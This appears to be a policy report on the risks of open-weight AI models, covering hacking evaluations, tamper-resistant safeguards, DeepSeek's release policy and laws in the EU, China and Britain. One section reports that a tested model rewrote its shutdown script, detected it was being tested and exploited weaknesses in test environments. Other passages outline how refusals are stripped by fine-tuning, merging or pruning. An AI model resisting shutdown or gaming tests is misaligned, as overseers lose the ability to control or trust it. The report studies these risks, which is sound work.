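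ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards turning a security flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June. K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models, whose weights are not public, reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

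The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would take roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The models started with access to the network. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading US models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two most reliable US models did so in six and seven of theirs.

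The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones. It had no defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and its designers had deliberately left a way through. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if someone tells it to and gives it initial access.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public can only use those models with the safeguards on. The gap between what an ordinary attacker can get from K3 and from a US model may therefore be smaller than the gap in their scores. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence.

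AISI had also measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. On the simulated network, it matched one released almost seven months before it. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, which tested a wider range of abilities, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026.

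AISI describes this gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Price is less of an obstacle to attackers than it was. One long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models from Anthropic, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

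### Would the case for gpt-oss hold now?

OpenAI's comparison with other open-weight models is now an even better argument for releasing a model like gpt-oss, because an attacker who can download Kimi K3 has little use for a weaker model. But a developer whose new model is the best available cannot use this argument. K3 scored eight points above GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench only about a month after GLM-5.2 came out, and the next developer can compare its model with K3.

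OpenAI's claim about absolute risk is harder to make for the strongest open-weight models of late 2026. In 2025, gpt-oss and o3 both failed OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. K3 has completed AISI's, though AISI used a different network and neither institute assessed K3 against OpenAI's definition of "High". Developers also work hard to fix the general failings that held gpt-oss back, because those failings affect ordinary customers too. Each generation of models may therefore become better at hacking without anyone training it to attack.

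There is less evidence about biology. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating its hosted product ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology. If open-weight models trail hosted models by less than a year in biology too, some may have reached that level by now. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help people solve laboratory problems. These scores do not show that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help.

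OpenAI's reasoning therefore still supports publishing models no more capable than those already available. To justify releasing the most capable models, a developer would need new evidence about absolute risk, which few publish. *Open Technical Problems* describes gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model known to have had hostile fine-tuning tests reported before release. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's model through an interface, so its results show how the model behaves as supplied, but not how it could behave after an attacker modified it. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that under a policy published in December, DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed ones.

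### Safeguards meant to resist tampering

Because ordinary refusal training is easy to remove, researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Besides unlearning, one approach is to simulate an attack during training and adjust the model until the attack works less well.

The inventors of these methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Other researchers have broken them much more easily. According to *Open Technical Problems*, the best result in tests by outsiders is resistance to several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Methods that hold out longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Filtering the training data has given longer-lasting protection in some tests.

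One reason for these failures is that the designers of a defence train the model against a narrow range of attacks, while an attacker can try any change to the weights and needs only one that works. Merging two models, deleting some of the weights or compressing them can also weaken safeguards, and researchers have barely tested defences against these methods. With enough data and training, an attacker can undo any safeguard, so a developer can at best make the work too expensive.

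A safeguard that costs $50 to break might still be worth adding, because it would deter casual users, at least until someone published an altered copy of the model. It would not deter the attacker in OpenAI's study, who could spend over a million dollars.

A developer could also keep part of the model on its own servers, tie the model to particular secure hardware, or publish it in encrypted form. *Open Technical Problems* describes these as intermediate steps before a full release, because users could not run the whole model independently. However, splitting a model slows it down, and a user may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Special hardware is too expensive for many developers, and existing encryption methods work only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than any leading model.

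### A model that rewrote its shutdown script

Refusals are meant to stop people from misusing a model, but a model might also act against the wishes of the person running it. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* that Concordia AI tested for such behaviour in DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, an open-weight model released on 13 August 2026. The model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

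DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but Concordia AI agreed its fee in advance and says that DeepSeek did not review or change the findings. A bigger reason for caution is that the model often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested, especially in the shutdown tests. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual, or it might do what the scenario seems to call for. The rate in ordinary use could therefore be higher or lower than 40%.

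Rewriting a script is also far from escaping human control. Concordia AI found that the model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods. In other tests, though, it sometimes took shortcuts by searching for the answers or exploiting weaknesses in the test environment.

Users' ability to remove safeguards matters less for this kind of risk. An attacker will switch off a guardrail on purpose, but a company that uses a model for office work wants to be able to shut it down, so it has good reason to install a guardrail and keep it on. It can also keep the shutdown controls on a separate machine that the model cannot alter. However, some people may download the weights and never add these protections because they don't know they need them. Developers could reduce this danger by supplying guardrails with the weights and having them on by default. That would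 not stop an attacker, and 12% would still be too high for a system that controls anything important.

An attacker might also lose control of a model after removing its safeguards, which would combine the two risks. Concordia AI did not test altered copies, so its results don't show whether removing refusals makes a model more likely to resist being shut down.

### Attackers using cheap open models

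Evidence of actual misuse is clearest for hacking and for sexual images of children. *Open Technical Problems* reports that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The best recent evidence on hacking comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November 2026. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using security-testing software that directs an AI model through the stages of an attack. The NCSC linked the lower cost of attacks to the wide availability of this software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted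 models.

The most prominent of these programs was Artex, which attackers reportedly used to break into systems at the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

The NCSC did not consider the attacks novel. They exploited known kinds of weakness, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. But the tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run on a large scale. They were easy to detect, though the agency warned that later versions might be stealthier. It said that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

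This is a more modest change than the simulated attacks might suggest, but it can still do a lot of damage. Automated tools can find an exposed password in minutes, even one that might have gone unnoticed for years when attackers had to search by hand. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of flaws software companies were finding. The NCSC's later post describes a rise in AI-assisted attacks, which does not necessarily mean that attacks overall had risen as much.

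Martin's account does not give separate figures for attackers who used open-weight models and those who bought access to hosted ones, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase to blame on open-weight models. Without them, some attackers would presumably have bought access from resellers instead. A hosting company can close a reseller's accounts once it finds them, but nobody can cut off an attacker who runs a model privately.

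Attackers may soon have better tools. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December the NCSC described a "significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which had no planted flaw. If both are closed models and open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, open-weight models could do the same by the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight developers will match the largest recent advances.

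## Laws and policies on releasing and possessing weights

A developer or its government can decide whether to publish a model's weights. Once the weights are published and the model can run outside the developer's service, the law can still act on people who host or keep copies. DeepSeek, the EU and China have each recently set or proposed conditions on release, and Britain has tried to outlaw one kind of model.

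### How DeepSeek decides what to release

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will decide which models people may download. A year earlier it had released the weights of its V3.2 model, apparently without testing the model's safety first, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek was not among the twelve companies that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists as having published a safety policy for their most advanced models by December 2025.

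*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that the summary had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day, although readers had saved copies. The article gives no reason. DeepSeek may have been correcting the document or reconsidering it.

Under the policy, DeepSeek approves a model separately for its hosted service and for download. It assesses four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* ("DeepSeek sets a 'threshold' for open-sourcing"), explains that loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. DeepSeek's testers have to establish what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that form of release reduce the risk enough. If a model might be offered for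 download, they repeat the tests with the hosted service's filters switched off.

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading models that outsiders can use only through an interface. 程 (2026) gives the fullest account of the resulting tiers in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* ("DeepSeek has just rewritten the rules! Not every model can be open-sourced").

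| Tier | How the model compares in one area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the leading hosted models | Analysis against "red lines", safeguards, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading hosted models | As for L2, plus a documented safety margin below the red lines |

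DeepSeek assigns a separate tier for each danger, so a model with a mediocre overall score could still be L3 for cyberattacks. The red lines, which come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, are meant to be absolute limits. Each describes a danger by who poses it, where the model is running and what the model enables that actor to do.

The policy also requires DeepSeek to estimate how much risk each release adds, individually and cumulatively. The cumulative estimate could reveal a problem that Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI identified, in which a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, adds up to a large increase in risk. But an L1 model needs only a routine assessment, however dangerous the model it is compared with. If another company publishes a model that is very good at hacking, DeepSeek can publish one that is slightly worse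 at it without a red-line analysis.

L3 may also apply less often than its strict conditions suggest. CAISI estimated in April that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind the leading closed models, and a developer that far behind will seldom match them. That could change if the leading companies slow down. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek publishes AI risk policy; open-sourcing its strongest models will face stricter review"), reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next generation of models from November to January to work on safeguards. Such a pause would make it easier for DeepSeek to catch up, and so to trigger its own strictest conditions.

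The committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can choose to invite outside experts. The policy separates the staff who test models from those who manage releases. Even so, DeepSeek makes the final decision and gains from releasing its models. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

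Outsiders will find it hard to check DeepSeek's risk assessments. ChinaTechNews points out that the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of safety margins. DeepSeek does promise to state with each model which risks it assessed, what the tests found and why it decided to publish the model. A reader could see that DeepSeek had done an assessment, but not how close the model came to a red line.

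Testing without filters is better than testing the hosted service, but it leaves the model's refusal training in place, which an attacker can also remove. To find out what such an attacker could do, DeepSeek would need to fine-tune the model against its own safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The policy gives priority to safeguards that still work after release, and DeepSeek says it filters its training data, the effects of which can last longer than those of refusal training. The policy also relies on licence terms that forbid harmful uses. DeepSeek publishes most of its models under the standard MIT licence, which has no such terms, so the company would have to add them, and criminals would be unlikely to obey them.

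The policy binds only DeepSeek. If DeepSeek withholds a model's weights, companies and researchers who want to keep data on their own machines will have to use an older or weaker model, while everyone else can still use the hosted version. It is too early to tell whether the policy will lead DeepSeek to withhold weights it would otherwise have released. The policy's tiers resemble a proposal in *Beyond the Binary* to decide how open a model should be by assessing its risks. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have said they will instead reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, so that they can publish the weights with less risk.

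### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers but does not forbid them to publish weights. Since August 2025, the developer of a general-purpose model has had to document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the developer publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, the Act waives the first two duties. The waiver does not apply to models with "systemic risk", whose developers must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

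The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, and in many large open-weight models they are a small fraction of the total. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold, even if the model had more than a trillion parameters in total. The European Commission can still classify such a model as a systemic risk because of what it can do.

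Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission (2025) describes the code's safety chapter as practices for managing risks from the most advanced models. In *AI Act Documents*, the chapter's drafters say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, reasoning that the Act's definition is mainly about capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

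People who modify a model mostly escape these duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one, with a provider's duties, only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Removing refusals takes far less. For $50, someone can rent an Nvidia H100 processor for 20 hours at $2.50 an hour and run roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/100,000 of that amount.

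This spares hobbyists and small companies from writing safety reports for every fine-tuned model. It also means the publisher of an uncensored derivative usually has no duties as a provider under the Act, so any protection has to come from the original developer. The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can request that the developer withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, a recall could remove the developer's copy from the web but not the copies people already have.

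European users can also lose access to models lawfully available elsewhere. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, gives no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Meta chose to impose this restriction, which the AI Act does not require. A territorial limit does little to stop the files from spreading, because someone in Paris can download a copy that a user in another country has uploaded.

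### Will Beijing limit releases?

According to Tech Policy Press, observers have predicted since January 2025 that China would force its developers to stop publishing weights, but the releases have continued. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) concludes that state support has contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models, but that this support is not guaranteed to last.

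China took its clearest step towards a limit on 16 October 2026, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the criteria for large models include training that took 10²⁶ operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten in certain assessments. The draft does not identify those assessments. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's, and DeepSeek V4 Pro falls below the size threshold, but a smaller model could still be covered if it ranked in the top ten.

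The draft separates technologies that companies may not export at all from those they may export with permission. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibited group includes the core technologies of large models trained on the state's key sensitive data, as well as AI agents that serve defence, core government work or vital information systems. These two categories would cover few public chatbots.

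Two other provisions matter more for ordinary open-weight models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases, and the government would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Together, these provisions suggest that a company might need permission to publish a powerful new model, but that anyone could then share it without permission. The controls would also not cover foreign customers' use of hosted services or what the Commerce Ministry calls lightweight deployment on users' devices, so models small enough for a home computer may be largely unaffected.

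Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that China's approach reflects a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in the country while selling access abroad. The ministry also cited the danger of AI systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. Reuters had reported in July that officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

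None of this bans open weights. Public consultation ended on 15 November, and companies have had to register certain technology transfers since the day the government announced the draft. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is not stopping releases now but is making clear that it could. Companies were still publishing models in December, when Alibaba released a new open 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 4th, according to headlines on TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

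If Beijing restricted exports of a model, its developer would find it hard to publish the weights only in China. People abroad could download them from a Chinese platform or get them from someone in China. A strict limit would therefore probably deprive Chinese companies and researchers of the weights too, unless the developer gave copies only to approved customers.

### When another country releases an equal model

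An attacker can use the best model that anyone has published, wherever it comes from. Suppose that one country holds back a model that would score *a* on a dangerous task, while the best open-weight model available from elsewhere scores *b*. The limit reduces the score available to an attacker by:

max(*a*, *b*) − *b*

If the other model is at least as good, the reduction is zero because an attacker can use that model instead, and the country's own users have still given up a useful model.

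Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored eight points higher on the ExploitBench hacking test than Z.AI's GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight alternative. If Moonshot alone had kept its weights private, attackers would have had the weaker model until another developer caught up. Z.AI released its more capable GLM-5.3 the following month, so the delay might have been short.

A limit covering all of China would have more effect, because both models came from there. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open-weight models. An EU limit on European developers would have much less effect, since attackers in Europe could keep using Chinese models.

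A limit that lasts only a few months still lengthens the preparation time AISI describes, unless someone steals and publishes the weights. A lasting limit would need agreement among the countries whose developers can build equally capable models. AsiaOne reports that in September the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. The channel could help them respond to a dangerous release, but it does not commit either country to preventing one.

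### Britain's offence for abuse-image generators

A government can make it a crime to possess certain models after they have been released. In February 2025 the British government proposed this in its Crime and Policing Bill for AI models made to generate sexual images of children. The bill would ban making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image-generator" (CSA means child sexual abuse), with a maximum penalty of five years in prison.

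The definition covers anything, including a program or electronic information, that someone has made or adapted to create such images or to help create them. A file of weights is electronic information, so it can be covered even without software to run it. The words "made or adapted" protect ordinary users of general image generators, which do not become illegal just because someone could misuse them. A copy that someone has fine-tuned on abuse images would be covered.

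The new offence addresses a gap in older law. Britain already punished people for making or possessing the images, including computer-made ones that look like photographs, but someone who held only the altered model, or had deleted its output, might have escaped those charges. The new offence also covers people who supply models without producing images.

Under a strict ban, developers risk committing a crime if they test whether a model can produce abuse images. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment that would let ministers authorise AI companies and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to do this testing. Authorised testers could check a model before its release, when the developer can still change it. Independent researchers and small developers without authorisation would still be at risk and may avoid the subject altogether.

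The prohibition should have little effect on other lawful users, because a model adapted for this purpose has no legitimate everyday use. The harder cases involve general models whose developers didn't know that the training data included some abuse images. A court would have to decide whether anyone had made or adapted such a model for the forbidden use.

### Removals by hosts and pressure from payment firms

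Hosts can act faster than courts. They can delete a file when someone reports it, without having to prove what its owner intended.

Removing a model works less well once it has become popular. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University found more than 1,000 known abuse images through LAION-5B, an index of web images that developers had used to train image generators. The organisation behind the index withdrew it and later issued a cleaned version. In August 2024, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator trained on part of that index, from its Hugging Face page. By then the model had been public for almost two years, and other users were hosting copies.

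Payment companies can pressure a host that earns money from its users. In May 2025, while under such pressure, Civitai, a large American site for sharing altered image generators, banned models that imitate real people. It still lost its card processor that month. In July, the news site 404 Media found that users had reuploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face after the ban.

The ban probably reduced use of the models even though they moved to another site. Some creators will not have bothered to upload their work again, and some users will not have found the new copies, particularly where these had obscure names. Nobody has published a count of how many people stopped using the models, so the size of this effect is unknown. Payment pressure does not stop people from sharing files for free.

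These measures also harm lawful users. Payment companies often object to legal adult material as well as illegal images, and a site that depends on them may remove both. An artist or researcher whose model is removed may be unable to challenge the removal in court, because the host is applying its own terms. Hosts can reduce mistakes by reviewing reports individually, but that is slow on a site with millions of files.

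Automatic checks are easy to evade. A host can calculate a digital fingerprint for each file and block uploads that match a known illegal model. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint and leaves the model's behaviour practically the same. The host would then have to run the model to find out what it does, which is expensive and, if the model generates abuse images, may be illegal without authorisation.

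### What a possession law can do about private files

A model on an encrypted drive at home gives the police no reason to look for it, so they usually need other evidence first, such as a payment, a message, a shared image or a report from someone who knows the owner.

In a British case from before the new offence, for example, a court in Bolton sentenced a man to 18 years in prison in October 2024 for crimes that included using software with AI functions to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. He had sold images online, and police identified him after he discussed his prices with an undercover officer in a chatroom, so they might never have found him if he had kept everything to himself.

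The offence of possessing a model would be most useful when evidence of this kind leads to a search. Police who seize a computer could bring a charge for the model even if they could not recover any images, and the model's files might help show that the owner had planned to make them. The offence would do less to help police find users who never trade or talk about what they make.

The law probably has only a modest deterrent effect on those users. Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, and the chance of being caught with a private file is low. Some people will still obey because they do not want to commit a crime, or because they fear that a later investigation will uncover the file. Their number is hard to measure because nobody knows how many private copies existed before the law.

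The law should have more effect on open trade. Sellers have to advertise, and police can find any advertisement that customers can find. Large hosts and payment companies also have more reason to act against a model when possessing it is a crime. Sellers may move to private groups or foreign sites, but that makes the models harder for newcomers to find. Margaret Roberts describes this kind of friction, though here it is used against a much smaller group of people, who may be more determined.

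Britain's approach works partly because its target is narrow. A similar offence for hacking would be difficult to write, since the same model can help a defender test a network and a criminal break into it. Banning every model capable of an attack would cover software that security companies and programmers use for ordinary work, but banning only models adapted for crime would miss Kimi K3, which attacked AISI's simulated network without being altered.

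A censoring state would face a similar choice. It could ban copies altered to answer political questions, such as Perplexity's version of R1, but people could switch to a foreign model that answers them without alteration. Banning every model trained on text about forbidden events would take useful tools away from companies and universities.

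## Does easy circumvention help or hinder AI safety rules?

People have found ways around nearly every kind of rule in the table below, from China's firewall to the refusals that developers train into models. How much this matters depends on each rule's purpose. The last column is a judgement about that purpose, because nobody has measured the point at which each rule fails.

| Rule | Point of enforcement | Survives the download of a model? | Measured uptake of ways around it | How many must bypass it before it fails |
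|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's block on foreign websites | Network | No | 5% of city dwellers surveyed in 2015 had ever got past it | A large share of the public |
| Russia's blocks on popular apps | Network | No | 36% used a VPN at least occasionally in March 2025 | A large share of each app's audience |
| Bars on ChatGPT in China and elsewhere | Hosted service and network | No | About 22% of Chinese preprints showed signs of its use by August 2023 | Many, if the aim is to keep overall use low |
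| China's rules for public chatbots | Service-side filters | No | Not measured | A large share of the public |
| Political training in models such as R1 | Weights | Yes, until someone alters the model | Not measured | A large share of the public |
| Safety refusals | Weights | Yes, until someone alters the model | 43.1 million downloads of altered models, by an unknown number of users | Possibly one, for a mass-casualty attack |
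| Guardrails on a model that resists shutdown | Software around the model | Only if the operator adds them | Not measured | Possibly one careless operator |
| DeepSeek's conditions for release | Decision to publish the weights | No | Too new to measure | One leak, or one equally capable model from elsewhere |
| Britain's ban on abuse-image generators | Law on possession | Yes, where police find the file | Not measured | No fixed number, since each user it deters reduces the harm |

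*Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested selected models and found that altered versions complied with an average of 74.1% of unsafe requests, compared with 18.8% for unaltered models. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, complied as often as models with 70 billion. But even an exact count of the people using altered models would be little help in judging safety, because safety depends on whether the few dangerous people are among them.

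### Ten people in a million

Suppose that 10,000 people in a hypothetical country of one million use an unrestricted local model. The other 99% use hosted services that follow the government's content rules, so the censor still shapes what they read.

The 10,000 might tell others what they learn. Chen and Yang estimated that a student in Beijing had a 12% chance of passing a given fact on to a roommate. If each of the 10,000 had three close contacts and the same chance of telling each one, about 3,600 more people would hear the fact, but more than 98% of the country still would not.

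Now suppose that ten of the million intend grave harm, such as releasing a pathogen, and that nine of those ten are among the 10,000. Refusals on hosted services then stop only one of the ten, so the same 1% uptake that leaves the censor 99% successful leaves the safety rule 10% successful.

This result depends on attackers seeking out unrestricted models. If the ten attackers used them at the same rate as everyone else, an average of 0.1 attackers would be among the local users, and refusals would stop almost all of the ten. In the example, an attacker is 90 times as likely as the average person to use an unrestricted model. Nobody knows the real ratio, but someone planning an attack has an obvious reason to look for an unrestricted model.

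The number of people who carry on with a harmful plan is:

people who want to do it × share who use an unrestricted model × share who get past other barriers

The usefulness of refusals depends on these quantities. The numbers below are also invented, and are based on the assumption that people give up when a hosted model refuses.

| Case | Want to do it | Use an unrestricted model | Give up after a refusal | Fail other checks | Carry on |
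|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave harm, determined attackers | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Grave harm, weak motives | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Minor and common harm | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Grave harm, determined attackers who also need materials | 10 | 9 | 1 | 7.2 | 1.8 |

Refusals work much better against people whose motives are weak. Someone who is angry for an evening may not bother to install a local model, though an app that made installation easy would reduce this effect.

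The minor harm might be a fraudulent refund claim that a chatbot could write in seconds. Refusals that prevent 9,000 of these claims help a shop, even though 1,000 people get around them. Margaret Roberts describes the same friction in censorship, which works because most people don't make the extra effort to get past it.

In the last row, attackers also need a material whose suppliers turn away 80% of them. An average of 1.8 attackers carry on with both safeguards, compared with 2 with the supplier check alone. Model refusals therefore prevent only 0.2 attacks, down from one without the supplier check. Controls on bank and social media accounts can work the same way, because a fraudster or a dissident with a local model still needs a way to reach people. Hackers face fewer such barriers because they need a way into the network but no laboratory.

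### Holding back the most capable models

If refusals cannot stop the nine determined attackers, another option is to keep the most dangerous models from them. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that developers should not publish some highly capable future models, "at least not initially". They were concerned about extreme risks, meaning serious physical harm or disruption to key functions of society, and thought that the models of the time probably did not yet pose such risks.

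Seger and colleagues accept that publishing ordinary software tends to help defenders more than attackers, because outsiders find bugs and developers fix them. They expect the balance to shift towards attackers as models become more capable. Flaws in a model take longer to understand and are harder to fix, and an attacker can remove its safeguards. Users also have less reason to install a fix, because a safety update often takes away something they could do before, whereas a software patch usually protects the person who installs it.

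As alternatives, they suggest releasing models in stages, giving vetted researchers access to the weights, and involving the public in decisions about AI. A staged release delays the benefits and may let competitors take customers. A vetted researcher could leak the weights.

In late September 2026, Anthropic called Z.AI's GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. But Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a general ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

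Amodei was responding to reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would stop law-abiding companies from using the models, but an attacker could ignore it. Amodei's own objection is that a ban would not address his main concern, that authoritarian governments could build the most powerful models and use them for war or repression. They could do this without publishing any weights.

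Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run AI models, organised an industry letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days after it was published, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic sells access to its models and has published none of their weights. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

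In practice, other developers may publish equally capable models. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that limits on American developers would keep such models from malicious people elsewhere (Hall, 2026, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*). In August, seven of the ten most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were already Chinese open-weight models. The availability of other models is a stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a delay, which still gives defenders some time.

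### Judging a release by the risk it adds

An attacker who could have managed with a search engine gains little from a published model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore propose judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what closed models and older technology already pose. They set out six steps for assessing each kind of misuse:

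1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open-weight models.
3. Establish how well existing defences work.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two cases in February 2024. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. Attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open-weight models. They judged the added risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because fine-tuned image generators made it much easier for people without technical skill to create images of a particular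 person, and many of these generators ran on a laptop or phone.

Kapoor and colleagues thought it infeasible to stop general image generators from spreading, but thought authorities could act against versions made for abuse. That judgement has held up well. Britain's offence makes a similar distinction for sexual images of children.

The judgement about software flaws is out of date. It assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. Since then, Kimi K3 has completed a simulated network attack, and the NCSC has linked cheap open models to a rise in AI-assisted attacks. These developments justify repeating the assessment, even though most of the attacks did not depend on discovering new flaws.

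Kapoor and colleagues also found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had left out part of the analysis, and so had not shown how much open-weight models added to the risks. This finding did not show that the risks were small.

The method is not enough to decide whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits and cannot be used to assess dangers that nobody has thought of. They also left out the possibility of AI systems taking control from people. Wallace and colleagues warned that many small increases in risk can add up.

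### Preparing before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, who studies AI policy, accepts that advanced AI may help people carry out terrible attacks but rejects the idea of keeping it from them indefinitely. Her reason, given in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025), is that although the most advanced model costs more to train each year, the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. A government can keep track of the few companies building the most advanced systems, but to restrict a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year.

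Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* also concludes that safeguards modelled on nuclear inspections are no longer enough, since nobody can detect misuse of a model that runs on local hardware.

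Instead, Toner would use the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability. During this time, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, prepare to make vaccines quickly, and help power and water companies improve their security. They could lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and by modestly delaying open releases.

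Toner's position is closer to that of Seger and colleagues than it appears in public debate. Toner favours a delay, and Seger and colleagues allow for publication once society is better prepared. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, also have in mind a delay of a year or two. The remaining dispute is over how long a delay should last and how much compulsion it justifies.

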